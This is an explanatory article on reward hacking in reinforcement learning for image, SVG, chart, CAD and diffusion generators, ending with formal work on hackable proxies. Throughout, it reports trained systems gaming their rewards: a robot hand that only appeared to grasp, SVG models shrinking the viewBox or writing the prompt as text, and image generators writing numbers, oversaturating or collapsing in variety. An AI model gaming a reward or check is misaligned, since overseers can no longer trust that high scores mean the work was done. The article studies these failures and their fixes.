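Even a reward that matched people's judgements perfectly would depend on what they could see. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. One robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

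A camera records the direction of each point but not its distance, so a hand around a ball and a hand well in front of it can look almost the same in an image. If two states produce identical images, no image-distance measure, learned code, vision-language model or person can tell them apart from those images. This limits Tian and colleagues' reply about force and touch. People may judge ordinary videos well without such information, but training on their judgements favours behaviour that looks right to them, even if it looks right only from one angle.

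Here the user wanted the hand to hold the object, so the evaluators' opinion of the video was another proxy. But for a painting, a viewer's opinion is close to the true objective, because the user wants a picture.

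## Language models that write code to reproduce an image

A user who asks a language model to convert an icon into code already has the picture, and wants code in order to enlarge the drawing without blurring it, change one colour or move one shape. A common format is Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a text format that lists shapes, such as circles and curved paths, with their positions and colours. A program called a renderer turns the list into pixels, drawing later shapes over earlier ones. An image-matching reward scores only those pixels, so it doesn't measure how the file is organised, much as it didn't measure the order of a painting agent's strokes.

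In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models with such a reward. They call the method reinforcement learning from rendering feedback (RLRF).

### Learning from a group of attempts

The model first went through supervised training on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files from GitHub. It learned to predict each token, a short piece of text such as a command or part of a number, from the image and the tokens before it. Nothing rendered the model's code at this stage, so a wrong digit in a coordinate counted as one wrong token whether it moved a shape slightly or sent it off the canvas.

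In the reinforcement learning stage, each action is a token and each episode is a complete program. The model picks tokens from a fixed list, so training can't backpropagate through the renderer the way Huang and colleagues did with brush strokes. Like SPIRAL, the model must learn from the score alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. For each image, the model writes a group of programs, the renderer draws them, and the reward function scores the drawings. A program's advantage is its reward minus the average of the group:

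Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G)/G.

Suppose the model writes four programs for one icon, and their average reward is 0.6:

| Program | Reward | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | Much more likely |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | Slightly more likely |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | No direct change |
| D | 0.2 | −0.4 | Much less likely |

To keep each update small, GRPO maximises

min(r·A, clip(r)·A),

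where r is the program's new probability divided by its old one, and clip(r) keeps r between 0.6 and 1.4. Once program A is 1.4 times as likely as before, making it still more likely gains nothing. The same is true of making program D less likely once its probability has fallen to 0.6 of the old value. The model then writes new programs and the process repeats.

If all four programs earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore sampled 64 programs per image and used a setting that made the model's choices more varied. Results improved steadily as they raised the number of programs from 8 to 64.

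GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. This penalty was dropped because the reward rose further without it. But it might have kept the code closer to the style of the files in the supervised training, and the image reward does nothing to preserve that style.

### What the reward measures

The total reward is a weighted sum of several terms. For the pixel term, the program rescales both images so that their pixel values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward is 1 minus the mean squared difference, with a minimum of −1. For grey images, a little algebra reduces this to

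R = 2ρ − 1,

where ρ is the correlation between the two images' pixel values. Uniform changes of brightness or contrast do not affect ρ, so a washed-out copy of a black and white icon can earn full reward.

The rescaling also removes an advantage that plain L2 gives to blank canvases. Suppose the target is a black disc covering 5% of a white canvas, and the model draws a disc of the same size that overlaps a fifth of the target disc. The mean squared error is 0.08, but a blank canvas would have an error of only 0.05. After rescaling, the correlation is about 0.16 and the misplaced disc earns −0.68. *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026), which later reused this reward, reports that a blank image earns −1, so the model does better to draw the disc.

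An edge term makes the same comparison after an edge detector has reduced both images to outlines. The program thickens and blurs the outlines before comparing them, which presumably gives some credit to edges slightly out of place.

A third term equals 1 minus twice the value of DreamSim, the learned metric that compares whole images. The paper calls this value a similarity, but it must be a distance, because otherwise the reward would fall as the images became more alike. Another version applies DreamSim to the outlines.

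Only the length term examines the code. If L is the program's length in tokens and L* is the length of the original SVG file, the reward is

1 − (max(0, L − L*/2)/L*)²,

again with a minimum of −1. For an original of 1,000 tokens, a program of 500 tokens or fewer earns 1, one of 1,000 earns 0.75, and one of 1,500 earns 0.

### Results

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the models on 500 fairly complicated SVG images. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter model with a general-purpose model and two programs that do not use a language model. VTracer traces the outlines of coloured regions, and LIVE adjusts a set of shapes to fit each image.

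| System | Mean squared error | LPIPS distance | DINO similarity | Length compared with the original file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.92 | 27.55 | 89.00 | 1,300 tokens shorter |
| VTracer | 4.25 | 11.66 | 95.75 | 12,900 longer |
| LIVE | 2.22 | 7.23 | 93.45 | 18,300 longer |
| Supervised model | 8.60 | 16.58 | 93.00 | 2,800 longer |
| The same model after RLRF | 4.01 | 9.74 | 96.31 | 248 longer |

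RLRF more than halved the pixel error and brought the programs' length close to that of the original files. It had little success without the supervised stage, leaving an error of 14.23. At test time, the researchers sampled five programs for each image and kept the one with the lowest pixel error, so some of the accuracy comes from this selection.

The measures gave conflicting results on kinds of images that were not in the training data. On a collection of icons, RLRF improved the 7-billion-parameter model's DINO and LPIPS scores but raised its pixel error from 6.16 to 7.38. The researchers point out that these icons are mostly thin black lines on white, where a small shift changes many pixels. In their table, SSIM fell on both emoji and fonts, from 81.85 to 73.87 for emoji, although they write that RLRF improved every measure on both.

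To find out what each reward contributes, they trained a smaller model with different combinations:

| Reward | Mean squared error | DINO similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 92.6 | 17.44 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 | 10.90 |
| Edges | 4.60 | 95.60 | 10.95 |
| Pixels and edges | 4.50 | 95.65 | 10.95 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 | 11.30 |
| DreamSim on edges | 4.85 | 96.00 | 11.35 |
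| Both edge rewards and length | 4.75 | 96.00 | 10.80 |
| All rewards | 4.55 | 96.00 | 10.75 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward matters a great deal for learning speed and that DreamSim alone performs poorly. The final scores hardly support the second claim. Every reward produced most of the improvement, and the model trained on DreamSim alone came within 0.13 of the pixel-trained model's squared error. Each row shows the best scores from a training run, without a margin of error, so differences this small may be chance. (The main results also give the starting model an error of 9.48 instead of 7.48, although its other scores are the same.)

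Pixel and learned rewards may agree here because a program can copy a simple graphic almost exactly. They can diverge more when every attempt is a rough copy, as with Schaldenbrand and Oh's thick brush. The table does not include code length, so it does not show how much the length term shortened the programs.

### Three ways to cheat

An SVG file declares its own drawing area, called the viewBox. The training program originally used the viewBox to set the resolution and shrank the target image to match. The model learned to declare a tiny area, such as 1 by 1, which removed nearly all the detail from both images. This made the comparison easier and the reward artificially high. The researchers fixed this by always rendering at the target's size.

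The length term caused a different failure, in which programs became shorter and shorter until the model stopped producing usable code. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the reward kept rising as programs shrank below half the original length, but the formula gives all those programs the same reward. It therefore encourages the model to shorten its code to that length but doesn't penalize shortening it further. The researchers tried giving very short programs a reward of −1, but found it more stable to start the length term at a weight of 0.1 and increase the weight gradually.

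They also trained a model to draw from written descriptions, rewarding it for how well CLIP matched the picture to the words. The model learned to write the description across the image. The researchers responded by deleting such text before rendering and adding a larger vision-language model as a judge. This stops the model from earning reward that way, but deleting text could also penalise a legitimate drawing of a sign or a poster.

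### A reward for each drawing command

GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage. If program A in the example contains one badly placed shape, training makes that shape more likely along with the good ones. Kaduri and colleagues addressed this by rendering the unfinished drawing after every command and rewarding the change in the image-matching score, as Huang and colleagues did for painting. Each token receives credit for later changes in the score, with each change multiplied by 0.9 for every token in between. A command averages about seven tokens, so the credit roughly halves from one command to the next. Kaduri and colleagues add this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

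They compared the rewards on illustrations, starting from the same supervised model:

| Training | Mean squared error | LPIPS distance | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.11 | 22.26 | 11,300 |
| Final picture | 5.08 | 16.89 | 5,700 |
| Each command | 2.27 | 12.28 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 9.79 | 2,500 |

The programs became much shorter even though none of these rewards included a length term. In a survey, 30 people judged which of two pictures better matched the target, without seeing the code. They chose the full method's picture over the one from the model trained only on the final picture in 74.0% of comparisons.

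Passing credit back without decay gave worse results. The decay may encourage the model to draw large areas before small details, as in painting, but Kaduri and colleagues did not measure the order in which it drew the shapes.

### Could a person edit the result?

Suppose a picture shows a red flower on a green stem. One SVG file might draw the flower as a circle and the stem as a rectangle. Another might build each from dozens of overlapping slivers, and a third might hide a blue square behind the flower. If all three render identically, they earn the same image reward, but only the first is easy to edit. A penalty on code length discourages the slivers, but it may also encourage the model to merge separate objects into one path, which makes them harder to move separately.

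Rodriguez and colleagues describe their model's programs as clean and editable. Their evidence is an example program that draws an apple, using rectangles for the background, paths for the main shapes and gradients for the shadows. They did not measure editability or ask anyone to edit the programs.

Zhu, Deganutti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis*, devised a way to measure it. They remove each shape in turn and record which pixels change. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture, and other networks locate them. The researchers can then work out which shapes belong to which object, edit those shapes and calculate

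edit precision = change in the chosen object / (change in the chosen object + change in other objects).

If recolouring the flower changes 80 units of the flower and 20 of the stem, the precision is 0.8.

On complicated pictures, files from five generators scored between 0.74 and 0.80, while the original files scored 0.56. Almost all the originals consisted entirely of paths. Design software had exported them automatically and merged separate objects to save space. Existing SVG files are therefore a poor guide to what a person would write by hand, and a model that imitates them may learn to produce tangled code before any reinforcement learning.

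VTracer tied with Claude for the highest score, although it used an average of 53 shapes per picture, compared with Claude's 27. The test finds the right shapes automatically, so it does not measure the effort a person would spend looking for them. It also excludes shapes whose removal has almost no visible effect, such as the blue square behind the flower, so a file full of hidden shapes could score well. Another weakness, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used the same object maps to choose the edits and to judge them.

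In *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization*, Xing, Xue and colleagues (2026) had eight professionals open generated SVG files in Adobe Illustrator and assess their layers, editability and redundant parts. Their own model had the best usability score, 4.06, but it was trained only on example code. Neither study tested RLRF, so the effect of its image reward on editability remains unmeasured.

Kaduri and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence from TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. After reinforcement learning, their model's diagrams matched the targets better, but one measure of similarity to the original code fell from 7.0 to 3.1. Another measure, based on the number of edits needed to turn one program into the other, improved slightly. The researchers expected some drift because their reward doesn't compare code. Code that differs from the original may be just as easy to edit, or easier.

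### Charts that look right but show the wrong data

Small visual errors matter more in a chart than in most pictures, because moving a bar or a label can change the data. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DINO's similarity score was above 0.99 although the copy had errors in the colour bar, the bubble positions and the vertical axis. The paper attributes this to DINO's training, which makes it insensitive to small shifts that do not change what a photograph shows.

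They trained a vision-language model, Visual-ERM, to compare two images and list the differences, with a severity for each. The reward for a program that renders is

1 + (1 − S/S_max),

where S is the total severity of its errors and S_max is the highest total in the batch for that type of task. A program with no detected errors earns 2, and the worst one that still renders earns about 1. One that fails to render gets no credit for rendering.

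They then compared rewards on three tasks. Higher scores are better:

| Reward | Charts to code | Tables to text markup | Images to SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Similarity of the table markup | – | 74.8 | – |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

Training on DINO helped with charts but worsened results on the other two tasks. On SVG images, it slightly raised CLIP similarity but lowered SSIM from 81.1 to 76.9. This suggests over-optimisation, because the images moved closer to their targets in one set of learned features but further away in local structure.

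Liu and colleagues' results show that a trained judge can be better than general-purpose features. They did not test a plain pixel reward, so the results do not show whether the judge is also better than pixel distance. The chart comparison may also favour Visual-ERM, because it learned from errors labelled by GPT-5 mini and half of the chart score comes from a GPT model's ratings. The SVG scores do not have this problem because they come from fixed metrics.

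Reading a chart's contents from its code avoids some visual errors but misses others. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a reward that intercepts the drawing commands to check the chart's type, layout, text and colours. A chart with overlapping labels can still earn the maximum reward of 1, so the system adds a model that judges the rendered image. *REChart* (2026) describes a reward for editing charts that includes similarity to the reference code and to a simplified tree of the chart's parts. This rewards structure directly, but it can penalise different but equally good code.

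### Web pages that work and objects that fit

A screenshot does not show whether a web page's buttons work. *WebVibe* (2026) describes a system that opens each generated page in a browser, tests its links and controls, and uses a vision-language model to compare several of its screens with reference images. The reward is

R = g × (0.5F + 0.5V),

where g is 1 if the page renders properly and 0 otherwise, F is the share of functional tests passed, and V is the average visual score. Any screen that the browser cannot reach counts as 0 in V. Suppose a site has four screens, and the model produces a perfect copy of the first with no working links. F is 0 and V is 0.25, so the reward is only 0.125. A reward based on a screenshot of the first screen would give it full marks.

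Programs for computer-aided design (CAD) produce solid objects, so a reward can compare their shapes in three dimensions. A common measure divides the volume that two objects share by the volume they cover together, which gives 1 for a perfect match. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) uses this as the entire reward, which allows training without reference code. *ReCAD* (2025) also compares images of the two objects using learned features, and uses the lower of the two scores as part of its reward, so a model cannot make up for a poor score on one measure by doing well on the other.

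Two CAD programs can produce the same object in different ways. One might make a hole by subtracting a cylinder from a block, so an engineer could widen the hole by changing one number. The other might assemble the block from small pieces around a gap. *ConCAD* (2026) tries to capture the designer's intentions by including design constraints in the reward, along with volume overlap and whether the program runs. The weights are 0.3 for constraints, 1.0 for overlap and 0.1 for running. If each term ranges from 0 to 1, a program that reproduces the shape exactly but satisfies no constraints still earns 1.1 out of a possible 1.4.

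## Image generators trained on learned scores of human preference

Someone who types "four wolves in the park" into an image generator has no target picture to compare the result with. Developers therefore often train generators to get high scores from a second network, which has learned from people's judgements which pictures they like. These scores are closer to the true objective than pixel distance is, since pictures are mostly meant to be looked at. But they are still a proxy, and generators have learned to raise them by using garish colours or making nearly the same picture every time.

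### Denoising as a series of actions

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as an action. The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy picture xₜ. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁, and the policy is the diffusion model. The reward r(x₀, c) depends on the finished picture x₀ and the prompt, and every earlier step earns 0.

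To make good pictures more likely, the training procedure has to work out how changing the network would change their probability. This is impractical for a whole picture, because countless paths through the noise could lead to it. It is easy for a single step, because the model calculates an average next picture and adds a known amount of random noise. Training therefore moves the network's parameters in the direction

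r(x₀, c) × Σ (over steps) ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

which makes every step towards a high-scoring picture more likely. In practice, Black and his co-authors first compared each reward with the average for its prompt.

Like the reward for a finished painting, this reward depends only on the final image. That isn't a problem here, because users don't care in what order the noise is removed. *DenseGRPO* (2026) estimates a reward for each denoising step to speed up learning. The method improved skills such as drawing the right number of objects, but image quality sometimes fell, and the paper warns that more accurate step rewards may make it easier to exploit the scorer.

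Many newer generators use flow matching, which normally involves no random choices after the initial noise. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added randomness at each step in a way that, in theory, leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. This let them use GRPO, the method of comparing a group of attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues applied to SVG code. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster.

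### Scores learned from choices between pictures

To train a preference scorer, researchers show people two pictures made from the same prompt and ask which they prefer. A standard way to learn from the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each picture a score s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two pictures have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring picture's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scorer to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Adding 10 to the score of every picture for one prompt would change none of these probabilities, so scores are only comparable between pictures for the same prompt. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that GRPO makes only such comparisons.

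*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes several scorers. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP tuned on people's preferences. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that relates images to text, and UnifiedReward is a multimodal language model that outputs a score. An older scorer, the LAION aesthetics predictor, learned from 176,000 individual ratings instead of paired comparisons.

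A scorer's training data covers only pictures that people have judged. If people usually chose the more colourful picture of a pair, and the data includes no pictures rejected for being too colourful, the scorer may learn that more colour is better. A generator trained on that scorer can then keep adding colour well past the point where people would object. This is called over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward continues to rise after the true objective has stopped improving.

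### Early failures

Black and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is now several generations old. When they trained it to score well on the aesthetics predictor, its output changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the change plausibly reflected the raters' taste, but not everyone who asks for a picture of a wolf wants an artistic drawing.

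In the best-known failure, a generator prompted for a certain number of animals learned to write something resembling the number on the picture. One result had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The reward came from LLaVA, a vision-language model, not from a preference scorer. LLaVA described each picture, and a second program measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The SVG model that wrote its prompt across the drawing later exploited much the same weakness in CLIP.

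In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues trained a slightly later version, Stable Diffusion v1.5, on ImageReward and scored its pictures with the aesthetics predictor during training. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 queries to the reward model. They had no automatic way to prevent over-optimisation, so for their sample pictures they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one from before the model deteriorated.

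### Higher scores and less variety

Liu and colleagues trained a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on three rewards. One used an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects, another checked the spelling of text on signs, and the third was PickScore. They ran each experiment with and without a penalty for moving away from the original generator. They then used other scorers to rate the pictures it made for a separate set of prompts:

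| Reward | Penalty | Rewarded score, before and after | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

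Without the penalty, the object and text rewards clearly damaged image quality. Training on PickScore without it raised both of the other scores, but the generator produced nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise. The scores in the table don't measure variety, because they rate one picture at a time. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the quality measures overlap with PickScore.

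*DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains why rating pictures individually reduces variety. Suppose a generator can answer a prompt with watercolours, which score 0.80, or photographs, which score 0.79. If a share p of its pictures are watercolours, its average reward is 0.79 + 0.01p. This is highest at p = 1, when the generator makes no photographs at all, even though they score only 0.01 less. The same would happen with a scorer that perfectly predicted what people think of each picture, although someone who asks for four pictures to choose from wants them to differ.

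Biased scorers worsen the loss of variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that high-scoring generators often converge on one style or overexpose every picture, and proposes correcting the scorer's output for its bias during training. Detecting this loss requires comparing a generator's pictures with each other. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) measures the average distance between pictures with LPIPS and DreamSim, and a larger distance means more variety.

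### A penalty for leaving the original generator

The penalty in Liu and colleagues' experiments uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the known solution to this problem. The best generator produces picture x with a probability proportional to

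p_original(x) × e^(R(x)/β),

where R is the proxy reward. If the original generator made watercolours and photographs equally often, then at β = 0.1 the best generator makes watercolours only e^0.1 ≈ 1.1 times as often as photographs. The penalty therefore preserves variety when the scores are close.

The KL penalty, weighted by β, also holds back rare pictures that exploit a fault in the scorer, up to a point. Suppose such a picture scores 1 point more than an ordinary one but was originally a million times rarer. At β = 0.1, its relative probability rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so it is still about 45 times rarer. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the picture becomes about 485 times more common than the ordinary one. To set β safely, the developer would have to know how much the worst fault can raise a score. A high β also suppresses unusual pictures that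 deserve their high scores, because the formula does not distinguish them from pictures that exploit a fault.

Black and colleagues cited earlier research on reward models suggesting that a KL penalty may achieve no more than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues disagree, because their penalised generator reached the same object score as the unpenalised one with much better image quality. But it needed longer training, and they still saw reward hacking on some prompts.

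GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, tries to avoid the slowdown by penalising only suspicious pictures. It calculates the share of the current batch that a picture outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it outscores on two other scorers, the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. A picture that outscores 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two has a gap of 0.70. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of pictures with the largest gaps. It also periodically replaces the original generator in the penalty with a recent copy, and reduces the reward for good pictures that closely resemble others in their group.

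These are the results for a generator trained to write text correctly:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty, 600 steps | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary penalty, 600 steps | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 21.03 |

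GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty and kept the other scores close to their original values. On the object task, it matched the unpenalised generator's accuracy of 0.95. Its HPSv3 score fell from the original generator's 9.70 to 9.27, while the unpenalised generator's fell to 6.73.

He and colleagues also report ImageReward and aesthetic scores as unseen measures, but GARDO used both to decide which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. The method cannot detect a fault that all its scorers share, because their scores would not diverge. Replacing the reference generator may also allow a slow drift, since each new penalty is measured from the latest reference instead of the original. The small declines between 600 and 1,400 steps are consistent with this drift but do not establish it.

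### Comparing pairs instead of maximising scores

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained another generator, FLUX.1-dev, on learned scorers. With HPSv2, the pictures became severely oversaturated around step 160 while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO calculates advantages. The version they describe subtracts the group's mean score from each picture's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A meaningless difference in score can therefore affect training as much as a large one. For example, four pictures with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as pictures with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

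In Pref-GRPO, a vision-language model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. UniGenBench, in the table below, measures how well pictures follow their prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges this, and its judgments matched the majority of five people 83% of the time.

| Reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
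| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Training an image generator on HPSv2 oversaturated its images and made them follow their prompts less closely, yet their PickScore and ImageReward scores both rose. A second preference scorer is therefore a poor check on the first if both reward the same features.

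Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, but Wang and colleagues' explanation is not entirely convincing. Their method also divides by the standard deviation, so four clearly ranked pictures, with win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, get the same advantages as before, from −1.34 to 1.34, however trivial the differences between them. Win rates do limit the effect of one extreme score. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65. With win rates, the top picture in a clear ranking has an advantage of 1.53, no matter how far ahead it is.

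Other evidence also suggests that the division is only part of the problem. When He and colleagues removed it, the text-trained generator's HPSv3 score rose from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the original 9.70. According to *CANDOR*, Flow-GRPO's code actually divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If so, a group with nearly equal scores would have small advantages even with the division.

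The row with converted scores separates the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. Using UnifiedReward's own scores to decide each comparison greatly reduced the darkening, so win rates help. But this change accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points by which Pref-GRPO beat UnifiedReward on UniGenBench. Most of the gain in following prompts probably comes from the pairwise judge. Comparing pairs cannot remove a consistent bias. If the judge always picked the darker of two pictures, the generator would still get a higher reward by making its pictures progressively darker.

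The comparisons take extra time, but not a prohibitive amount. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight pictures, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16.

### Combining several scorers

Wang and colleagues found that adding CLIP's score to HPSv2 brought the UniGenBench score back to slightly above its original level but only partly reduced the oversaturation. A sum may not be enough because one scorer's error can outweigh the other's. If one overrates an oversaturated picture by 0.3 and the other underrates it by 0.1, the sum still overrates it by 0.2, and the generator is still rewarded for making it.

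Hong and colleagues got a similar result with Janus-Pro, which generates pictures piece by piece instead of by denoising. Training with HPS as the reward led to vivid colours, while using an object detector led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. Combining the two rewards gave steadier progress, but the colours were still too strong. Distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and similar defects appeared with every reward they tried.

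They then tested whether scorers penalise such defects, using 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture was defective. With ties counted as half, HPS scored the defect-free picture higher 53% of the time, UnifiedReward 65% and ImageReward 68%. The aesthetics predictor did so 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Because none of these scorers penalises the defects reliably, combining their scores cannot discourage the defects.

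Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, a scorer for defects. They asked a vision-language model whether a picture contained anything unrealistic, and used about 200 labelled examples to refine the question's wording automatically. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS and the object detector raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

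On the same benchmark, the generator scored only 0.36 for realism before training and 0.45 after training on HPS alone. By this measure, the generators that Hong and colleagues describe as hacking their rewards were more realistic than the original. Either training improved the pictures in other ways that outweighed the defects, or the benchmark also fails to detect defects.

### Updating the scorer during training

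A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as the generator moves away from the pictures in the scorer's training data. *CoRe* (2026) argues that reward hacking comes mainly from this unreliability on new kinds of pictures rather than from general inaccuracy. In its example, a small video generator trained on a fixed scorer earned increasing reward while image quality declined. The paper argues that penalties only delay the problem, and proposes continually refitting the scorer to the generator's current output.

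The new training data still needs labels. Mao and colleagues' adversarial method avoids the need for human labels by treating a set of reference images as better than whatever the generator makes. When the reward was text accuracy, their generator won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics. But the method would penalize a generator whose images had become better than the reference images.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a scorer and a generator that adapt to each other can also settle on shared errors, and recommends anchoring the process in outside human preferences or strong adversarial competition. If people judged the generator's latest pictures, the scorer in the earlier example would receive its first examples of pictures that lost because they were too colourful. But the generator would then start producing other kinds of picture, and people would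 have to judge those as well.

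## What is known about misspecified rewards in general

Researchers have found the same kinds of failure in games, traffic simulations and language models as in painting agents and robots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the general problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot can earn reward without making the office any cleaner, by closing its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or by making new messes to clear up if it is rewarded for each mess it clears.

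The classic real example comes from a boat-racing game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 account by Clark and Amodei of a boat that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A boat that races normally also collects points, so the score looks like a reasonable proxy until an agent discovers that circling earns more points.

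Amodei and colleagues argue that such failures have general causes beyond careless design. One cause is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A cleaning robot that does more work usually uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. Another cause is that an agent can often check its goal only through imperfect sensors, as with the robot hand that merely appeared to grasp an object.

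Several remedies proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) resemble ones that image researchers later tried. One was to make the reward function an agent that looks for cases where the trained system is wrong, which the paper compared to adversarial training. Another was to combine several rewards, though the paper warned that some bad behaviour might fool all of them, as happened with the image scorers that failed to penalise distorted limbs. The paper gave no formal definition of reward hacking and reported no experiments, but both came later.

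### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues compare policies by their expected return, J. By their definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so a proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, though useless for training.

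Suppose a painting agent has three policies to choose from, and the proxy gives 10 points for a finished portrait and nothing for anything less:

| Policy | Value to the viewer | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: finishes the portrait | 10 | 10 |
| B: paints the face but no background | 8 | 0 |
| C: leaves the canvas blank | 0 | 0 |

With only these three policies, the proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it does not distinguish B from C. If the agent can also choose at random, following A half the time and C the other half, the proxy becomes hackable even though neither reward has changed. This mixed policy earns an average of 5 from the proxy, compared with 0 for B, but is worth only 5 to the viewer, compared with 8 for B.

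A better score for B solves the problem only if it is exactly 8. If the proxy gives B 7 points, an agent that follows A 75% of the time and C otherwise earns more, at 7.5. The viewer also values this mixture at 7.5, but values B at 8. For any score other than 8, some mixture of A and C will beat B by one measure and lose to it by the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same value. The same holds if the agent uses only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, or only policies that rarely act at random. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor an exact copy of the true ranking, as in the example with only A, B and C. A neural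 network can usually represent infinitely many policies but not every possible one, and whether such a proxy exists then depends on the set.

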